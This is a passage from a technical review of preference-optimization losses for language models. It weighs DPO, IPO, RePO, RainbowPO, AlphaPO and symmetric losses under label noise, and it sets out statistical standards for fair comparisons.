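| SLiC | 48% | 48% | 49% | 52% |

GPO is the general family of losses from Tang and colleagues. Spangher and colleagues do not name the function f they use for it. SLiC has a separate supervised term, as in the 2023 method.

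On summaries, DPO and IPO tie under the larger judge, but with 200 prompts a comparison between two losses can reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. On dialogue, DPO leads IPO by 18 points (3.7 standard errors) under the same judge. The choice of prompts can't plausibly explain that gap, and random errors by the judge would shrink it by pulling both win rates towards 50 percent. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently best algorithms, yet on dialogue it did no better than the model it started from.

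Unequal tuning remains a likely cause, because equal budgets give each loss the same number of chances to score well by luck but don't ensure that its grid includes its best setting. The grids for beta differed (0, 0.1 and 0.5 for DPO; 0, 0.5 and 1.0 for IPO), and a beta of 0 makes no sense in the usual formulas, since it gives DPO a constant loss and IPO an infinite target. Beta must mean something else in this study, so readers can't check whether the two grids covered equivalent ranges. On every task, DPO did best at the smallest learning rate tried, which suggests that its best rate lay outside the grid. Spangher and colleagues also first filtered the runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, and a run that does well on these may not have the best win rate.

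### What a comparison should report

The more of the following a study reports, the more a reader can trust its claim that one loss beats another or that two losses tie.

- Seeds. After the search, the experimenter retrains the chosen setting of each loss with new seeds, at least five and preferably ten or more, and reports every score. Identical scores under different seeds usually mean that the seed isn't reaching the training program. Colas and colleagues advise estimating the spread from at least 20 runs, because small samples tend to understate it. Few groups can afford that with large models, but a small model can give a rough figure.
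- Equal search. Each loss gets the same number of runs and a range of beta that covers the same strengths on a common scale. If the best value lies at the edge of a grid, the grid needs extending. The report lists every value tried, along with the library version and whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities.
- Held-out selection. The experimenter chooses beta, the learning rate and the checkpoint on prompts that the final benchmark does not contain. New seeds and new questions together remove the luck of the best run.
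- An interval on the difference. Two separate intervals that overlap do not establish a tie, so the report gives one interval for the gap itself, covering both seeds and questions. Scoring both models on the same questions narrows it. With separate questions and win rates near 50 percent, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 4,400 prompts per loss.
- A smallest gap that matters, fixed in advance. If 2 points would change the decision, an interval from −1 to +1 supports a tie, and one from −3 to +3 leaves the question open.
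- The number of comparisons. A study of 20 losses needs a stricter threshold than a study of two, and enough runs to detect a useful gap at that threshold. Colas and colleagues show why even a single comparison can mislead: they ran one algorithm ten times, split the runs into two groups of five, and obtained a "significant" difference with p = 0.031.

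## Causes of gaps that remain after tuning

A paper that introduces a new preference loss seldom changes only f. It may also change the number that f acts on, the model that ranked the answers, or the length of training, so a lead over DPO can't be attributed to f alone. To find the cause of a gap that remains after tuning, a reader needs to know how much of it remains when only f differs, and whether DPO's beta was tuned over a fair range.

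### RePO: a hinge on a different margin

The most direct recent claim for loss shape comes from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*. They replaced SimPO's logistic function with a hinge. Their loss is

max( 0, γ − M ), where M = log π(y_w) / n_w − log π(y_l) / n_l,

and n_w and n_l are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. M is SimPO's margin, which averages over tokens and has no reference model. A pair gets a constant push until M reaches γ and none after that.

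γ plays the same role as beta in this method, although Wu and colleagues present the method as having no beta. The loss equals γ · max(0, 1 − M/γ), which is a hinge with beta = 1/γ. When they varied γ from 0 to 1 on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the win rate rose and then fell, as it does in a beta sweep, and was highest at γ of about 0.4 to 0.6.

The hinge is also a limiting case of SimPO. When SimPO's loss is written as −log σ(β(M − γ)), γ sets the value of M around which the gradient fades, and β sets how abruptly it fades. As β grows, the fade becomes a step at M = γ. Wu and colleagues ran SimPO with γ fixed and β set to 1, 3, 5 and 10, and its win rate rose with β and levelled off near RePO's.

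RePO beat DPO by 3.2 to 10.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 across four settings. Two of those settings also include runs of both functions with both margins, which separate the effect of the function f from that of the margin.

| Model | Margin | Logistic | Hinge | Gain from the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO's ρ | 48.2 | 50.3 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO's M | 55.6 | 57.7 | +2.1 |
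| Gemma 2 9B | DPO's ρ | 70.4 | 73.8 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SimPO's M | 72.4 | 73.6 | +1.2 |

On Llama, switching to the hinge adds 2.1 points with either margin, and switching to SimPO's margin adds 7.4 points with either loss function. The shape of the loss therefore accounts for less than a quarter of RePO's 9.5-point lead over DPO on that model. On Gemma, the hinge with DPO's own margin matches RePO, so averaging over tokens and dropping the reference model gained nothing once the loss was a hinge.

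Even the hinge's lead of 2 to 3 points may be an overestimate. DPO's search covered betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 at four learning rates, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best beta on a similar Llama model was 0.003, below the bottom of that grid. The paper doesn't give the threshold used for the hinge on ρ, so readers can't check whether the two searches covered the same strengths. Each score also comes from a single trained model. With a standard error of about 0.8 points per score, a gap of 2.1 is a little under two standard errors of the difference, without counting variation between seeds. The hinge also led on Arena-Hard, by 3.0 and 5.4 points on DPO's margin, so chance alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

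RePO's lead over SimPO, 0.2 to 2.9 points, may also reflect an incomplete search over SimPO's settings. The listed SimPO grid stops at β = 8 and γ = 1.6. In this form of the loss, the push to widen the reward margin fades once the margin reaches about γ/β, so a threshold of 0.4 at β = 8 would need γ = 3.2. Other experiments in the paper did use SimPO at β = 10 with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, so the listed grid may be incomplete. If it is complete, the search left out the SimPO settings that most resemble RePO.

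In the same results, RePO beat SLiC-HF, the 2023 method, by 6 to 24 points. Both use a hinge, but SLiC-HF applies it to raw summed log-probabilities and adds a supervised term. Two of SLiC-HF's four sets of scores are identical to those Meng and colleagues had published, and the list of search ranges has no entry for it, so Wu and colleagues probably did not retune it. Even so, two methods with the same f differ here by far more than two methods with the same margin.

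### RainbowPO: the loss function as one component among seven

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) sorted the changes in more than ten DPO variants into seven components and tested them separately. (This is not the group that introduced SLiC-HF.) They followed the Instruct recipe of Meng and colleagues with Llama 3 8B, and ranked the model's answers with the reward model ArmoRM. The baseline was DPO with its own tuned beta, and most variants trained for three epochs.

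The table shows the effect of adding one component to DPO. The average covers raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates under two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

| Component added to DPO | Average change (points) | Length-controlled change, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | +2.39 |
| Scaling by prompt | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Rejection sampling of answers | +0.09 | +0.99 |
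| Mixed reference model | +0.04 | −1.70 |
| Constant margin | −0.74 | −0.18 |
| Squared loss in place of logistic | −1.21 | −2.35 |

Changing f to the squared loss, which turns DPO into IPO, gave the worst average result of the six. The deficit is small, though, and with Llama 3 70B as judge the squared loss led by 0.35 points on the length-controlled win rate. The best beta was 0.001 for the squared loss and 0.01 for DPO. In the paper's formula for IPO, this beta equals τ, so the tenfold ratio is at the top of the range that Gorbatovski and colleagues found. DPO and IPO again perform about equally when each uses its own best beta.

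Only length normalization gave a clear gain, and part of that may come from a higher learning rate. Zhao and colleagues state that they searched only beta when they added length normalization, but their table of settings lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for the normalized version and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for plain DPO.

The full RainbowPO method raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9 percent for the starting model to 51.7 percent. DPO accounts for most of that rise, since it reached 43.7 percent with the same three epochs and an adjusted learning-rate warm-up. RainbowPO's lead over a tuned DPO is therefore 8.0 points. Adjusting the warm-up alone improved DPO by 1.8 points, which by the GPT-4 measure is more than any component added except length normalization.

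The 8-point gain comes from length normalization, a mixed reference model and scaling by prompt, not from f, which stays logistic throughout. The gain is hard to divide among the three because they interact. Zhao and colleagues gained 3.2 points by adding the mixed reference model after length normalization, but lost only 1.1 by removing it from the full method.

Training length also changed the gaps. SimPO led DPO by 10.0 points after one epoch and by 4.7 after three epochs with both methods retuned. The gap shrank because DPO gained almost 6 points with more training, while SimPO barely improved. Someone who compared the methods only after one epoch would have attributed the full 10-point lead to SimPO's loss.

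### The same baseline in three studies

A third study, *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025), also started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used ArmoRM to rank the model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, so the three studies can be compared. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Study | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 1 epoch | 48.2 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
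| Gupta and colleagues, 1 epoch | 47.2 | – | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 1 epoch | 38.0 | 34.8 | 48.0 | 48.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 3 epochs | 43.7 | – | 48.4 | 51.7 |

DPO's score after one epoch varies by 10 points between studies that nominally use the same starting model and data recipe, and SimPO's varies by 7.6. Each study's own method scores highest in that study, yet Wu and colleagues' SimPO baseline beats both AlphaPO and RainbowPO as their inventors trained them. Differences in software, decoding or hyperparameter search could contribute. A lead of 2 or 3 points over a baseline is therefore convincing only if that study's baseline is strong.

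SimPO beats DPO in every row, by 4.5 to 10 points. Both losses use the logistic function, so the gap must come from the quantity each one passes to that function or from the hyperparameter search.

### Changes to the number inside the loss

Most modifications of DPO keep the loss −log σ(u) and change u. In the table, r_w and r_l are the log-ratios of the policy's probability to the reference model's for the preferred and rejected answers, and ρ = r_w − r_l. The reference model's log-probability margin for the preferred answer is Δ_ref = log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l).

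| Change | u | When a new beta could reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | βρ | – |
| Length normalization | β( r_w / n_w − r_l / n_l ) | If all answers have the same length |
| No reference model | βρ + β · Δ_ref | If Δ_ref is zero for every pair |
| Constant margin | βρ − γ | Approximately, near the reference model |
| Margin that varies by pair | βρ − γ(pair) | If γ(pair) is nearly constant |
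| Scaling by prompt | φ(x) · βρ | If φ is the same for every prompt |

Length normalization changes the relative weight of the two answers in the loss. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, a unit of log-probability counts four times as much for the rejected answer as for the preferred one.

Removing the reference model is equivalent to giving each pair its own margin. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability 20 higher than the rejected one. Then u starts at 2, and the initial push is 0.12 instead of DPO's 0.5. If the rejected answer's log-probability is 20 higher, the push is 0.88. Training without a reference thus concentrates on pairs that the starting model gets wrong, whereas DPO weights all pairs equally at its first step. Gupta and colleagues derive the same identity by adding a reference model to SimPO,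 which turns its constant γ into a margin that differs for every pair.

Zhao and colleagues used this identity to interpolate between the two methods. Their mixed reference weights the real reference model by α and a constant margin by 1 − α, so α = 0 is SimPO and α = 1 is DPO with length normalization. The best α was 0.25, closer to SimPO.

Adding a constant margin γ to plain DPO does very little that changing beta can't do. The slope of −log σ(βρ − γ) at ρ = 0 is −β · σ(γ), and its curvature is β² · σ(γ) · σ(−γ). By the curvature rule, the loss behaves near the reference model like DPO with beta multiplied by 2σ(−γ), which is 0.54 at γ = 1. If beta is already at its best value, adding γ makes the regularization too weak. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who saw DPO's win rate fall steadily as γ increased.

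Margins that depend on the pair add information that beta can't supply. R-DPO, for example, subtracts α(n_w − n_l), so a preferred answer that is longer than the rejected one needs a larger margin. R-DPO did not consistently improve on DPO in Wu and colleagues' four settings, where the differences were +0.1, +1.1, +3.4 and −2.1 points.

Some methods add a second loss instead of altering u. SLiC-HF and CPO add −λ · log π(y_w), a supervised term on the preferred answer. Since r_w = ½ρ + ½(r_w + r_l), this term pushes up both the margin ρ and the sum r_w + r_l, which a function of ρ alone cannot act on. Adding the term to length-normalized DPO lowered the average win rate by 2.3 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The calibration terms in Cal-DPO, covered with the pointwise losses, also act on r_w + r_l.

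AlphaPO changes the score in a subtler way. Writing c for an answer's average negative log-probability per token, SimPO's u is β(c_l − c_w) − γ. Gupta and colleagues replace it with

u = (β/α) · ( e^(α·c_l) − e^(α·c_w) ) − γ,

which becomes SimPO as α approaches 0. They call α the shape of the reward. The function f is still logistic, so this is a change to the margin and not to the loss shape in the sense of this comparison. For small α, the first term is approximately

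β(c_l − c_w) · ( 1 + α · c̄ ), where c̄ is the average of c_w and c_l.

To a first approximation, AlphaPO is SimPO with a larger beta for pairs whose answers have low probability under the model. At α = 0.25 and a typical c̄ of 1, beta rises by a quarter overall. Ordinary tuning could match that increase, so only the variation between pairs is new.

On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, AlphaPO led DPO by 5.8 to 11.1 points in four settings. The AlphaPO paper's main text describes tuning α for each model but not how widely beta was searched for DPO. Its DPO score on Llama with ArmoRM data is within a point of Wu and colleagues', so at least that baseline was not unusually weak. AlphaPO's lead over SimPO, which differs only in α, was about 3 points on Llama and Mistral with one ranking model, 1.4 on Llama with the other, and 0.4 on Gemma. On Arena-Hard with Gemma, AlphaPO trailed DPO by 3 points.

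Gupta and colleagues plotted KL divergence during training and found that AlphaPO and SimPO stayed at similar distances from the starting model, while AlphaPO had the higher win rate. This suggests that the gap comes from the score rather than the distance moved. However, they note that an earlier method, f-DPO, applied the same family of rewards without length normalization, and no value of α did better than α = 0, which is ordinary DPO. The benefit of α therefore seems to depend on SimPO's per-token average, and on the evidence so far it is between 0 and 3 points.

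### Mislabelled pairs

Wrong labels are the strongest theoretical reason for loss shape to matter after tuning. If a model has correctly learned that answer A beats answer B, but the dataset labels B as better, then βρ is strongly negative on that pair. The shape of the loss determines how strongly the wrong label pushes the model toward B. The table gives the push at βρ = −4 as a multiple of the push at zero.

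| Function | Push at βρ = −4 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 55 times | unlimited |
| Squared (IPO), truncated quadratic | 5 times | unlimited |
| Logistic (DPO) | 2 times | unlimited |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 time | unlimited |
| Savage | 0.14 times | 1 |
| Sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(βρ)) | 0.07 times | 1 |

Unbounded losses give the pairs that most contradict the model at least as much weight as any others, while bounded losses give them almost no weight.

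Wrong labels do little harm when the model can set each margin separately and has plenty of data. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, a true preference p becomes (1 − 2ε)p + ε in the data, which is on the same side of one half as p if ε is below one half. For the squared loss, the target 2p − 1 shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε on every pair, so multiplying beta by 1 − 2ε cancels the shrinkage exactly. The logistic targets shrink by different factors on different pairs but keep their order.

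Real models share weights between pairs, and there an unlimited loss can go wrong at every beta. The following case is constructed to show how. A model has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and the data hold three kinds of pair:

- A-pairs, a quarter of the data, with βρ = a;
- B-pairs, a quarter of the data, with βρ = 0.05a + 0.25b;
- C-pairs, half of the data, with βρ = 0.05a − 0.05b.

Before any labels are flipped, the preferred answer in every pair is the better one. With these correct labels, the logistic loss keeps falling as a grows, and all the pairs end up in the right order. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, the logistic loss has its minimum at a = 1.64 and b = 2.60. At that point βρ is −0.05 for the C-pairs, so half of the data is in the wrong order. Changing β only rescales a and b together, so it can't change the sign of βρ.

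The flipped A-pairs cause this. Once a is large, they pull it back at nearly full strength and hold it near 1.6. The model can then fit the B-pairs only by raising b, which hurts the C-pairs. With the sigmoid loss, the pull of the flipped A-pairs fades as a grows, and gradient descent from zero puts all three kinds in the right order. (The squared loss gets the C-pairs wrong even with clean labels, because it also holds a near a fixed target.)

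The sigmoid's resistance follows from a simple identity. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. With a share ε of labels flipped, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · K.

Random label flips multiply the clean loss by a positive number and add a constant, so the best model is the same with or without them. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this result from classification to preference training and call the method SymPO. They also show that one-sided errors reduce to the same case, because swapping the two answers in a pair flips its label. Their proof assumes that errors don't depend on the particular pair, but they point out that annotators are more likely to confuse similar answers.

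A symmetric loss, one where ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K, retains which answer people prefer but discards how strongly they prefer it. With K = 1, a pair with true preference p above one half has an expected loss of (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · ℓ(z) at margin z. For the sigmoid loss, this keeps falling as z grows, whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. No finite margin is optimal, so only the shrinking gradient and early stopping limit how large the margin gets.

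Nishimori and colleagues first trained small image networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to predict the larger digit. With clean labels, accuracy was 89.8 percent with the logistic loss and 91.2 percent with the sigmoid. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, it fell to 66.2 percent with the logistic loss and 80.9 percent with the sigmoid, and the hinge loss did about as badly as the logistic. A linear loss, which is symmetric but unbounded, reached only 77.7 percent on clean labels, so symmetry alone doesn't make a loss good.

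They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs each from Anthropic's dialogue data and from UltraFeedback, flipping different shares of the labels. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with reference answers.

| Dataset | Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic dialogue | Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
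| UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid leads in every column. Its lead on UltraFeedback grows from 3.0 points without flips to between 5.2 and 5.8 with them, and its lead on the dialogue data grows from 1.3 to about 2.5. Noise can explain only this growth, roughly 1 to 3 points.

The rest of the gap looks like a difference of scale. All methods ran at β = 0.1. At βρ = 1, the gradient of the sigmoid loss is still 79 percent of its starting value, compared with 54 percent for the logistic loss, so at equal β the sigmoid restrains the model less. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best β on UltraFeedback with the same 3B model was 0.01. DPO was therefore probably over-regularized here, and a loss that restrains the model less would win for that reason alone. The growth of the gap could also be due to untuned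 β, since the best β may change with the noise rate.

Nishimori and colleagues also tested rDPO, which corrects DPO's loss for label noise. Even when given the true noise rate, it scored within half a point of DPO in every column. Either the correction fails on a dataset of this size, or noise isn't the main reason that DPO trails. The ten seeds behind each score varied only the generated answers, so the significance tests don't cover variation between training runs.

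The theory behind bounded losses is sound, and the digit experiment shows a large effect for a network trained for 100 epochs on few examples. For language models, the case for a bounded loss still needs a sweep of DPO's beta at each noise rate. The Savage loss, whose gradient also shrinks on badly misranked pairs, did no better than the others in Tang and colleagues' sweep on human-labelled summaries.

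### Where the answers come from

How the preference pairs are made can matter more than the choice of loss. In two of Wu and colleagues' settings, Llama 3 8B Instruct learned from its own answers, and the settings differed in which model ranked those answers. Switching the ranking model to ArmoRM raised DPO's score by 8.0 points, IPO's by 4.7 and SLiC-HF's by 7.0. Gupta and colleagues made the same switch and also found a gain of 8.0 points for DPO. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, changing only the loss function f moved scores by at most 3.4 points.

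Those answers came from the starting model before training. With online training, the choice of f should matter less. Take pairs sampled from the current model, and expand f around zero as in the curvature rule. The slope term gives 4β · f′(0) times the gradient of W, the model's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. The curvature term gives 2β² · f″(0) times the gradient of the KL divergence, by the calculation used earlier for the dataset penalty. So while βρ is small, each smooth loss performs gradient ascent on

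W − β · ( f″(0) / (2 · |f′(0)|) ) · KL.

In online training, the curvature term acts as a true KL penalty. The choice of f affects only the coefficient of this penalty, and tuning β can set that coefficient to any value, which removes one cause of gaps between losses. For IPO the coefficient is τ, the regularization strength in the original IPO objective. For DPO it is β/4, with the same factor of four as in the conversion between the two losses.

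This implies that tuned DPO and IPO should perform about equally well online as long as the scaled margins stay small. The online comparison by Spangher and colleagues fits this prediction on summaries but not on dialogue, where a poorly placed tuning grid may have lowered IPO's scores. SLiC's low scores there don't test the prediction, because its supervised term changes more than f.

Zhao and colleagues used rejection sampling before training to make the answer pairs resemble the output of an ideal model. This improved on DPO by only 0.09 points on average, and it lowered the score by 0.9 points when combined with length normalization.

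### A test of cause

Three experiments, in this order, are enough to place most gaps.

1. Refit the rival. Give DPO, or whichever loss is behind, its own full search over beta and the learning rate. If the gap closes, the cause was tuning.
2. Compare at equal KL. Plot the reward-KL curves of both methods. If they coincide, the gap is a difference of scale.
3. Swap only f. Keep the margin, the data, the added terms and the training schedule of the winning method, put the rival's f back, and retune beta. A gap that survives is due to loss shape. If it disappears, the cause lies in the margin, the data or the schedule, and swapping these back one at a time will show which.

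Comparing the hinge loss with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 20 tuning runs, covering five regularization strengths and two learning rates for each loss. Running each loss's best setting with five new seeds adds 10 more. At three to six hours per run, the whole test takes about four to eight days on one eight-GPU machine.
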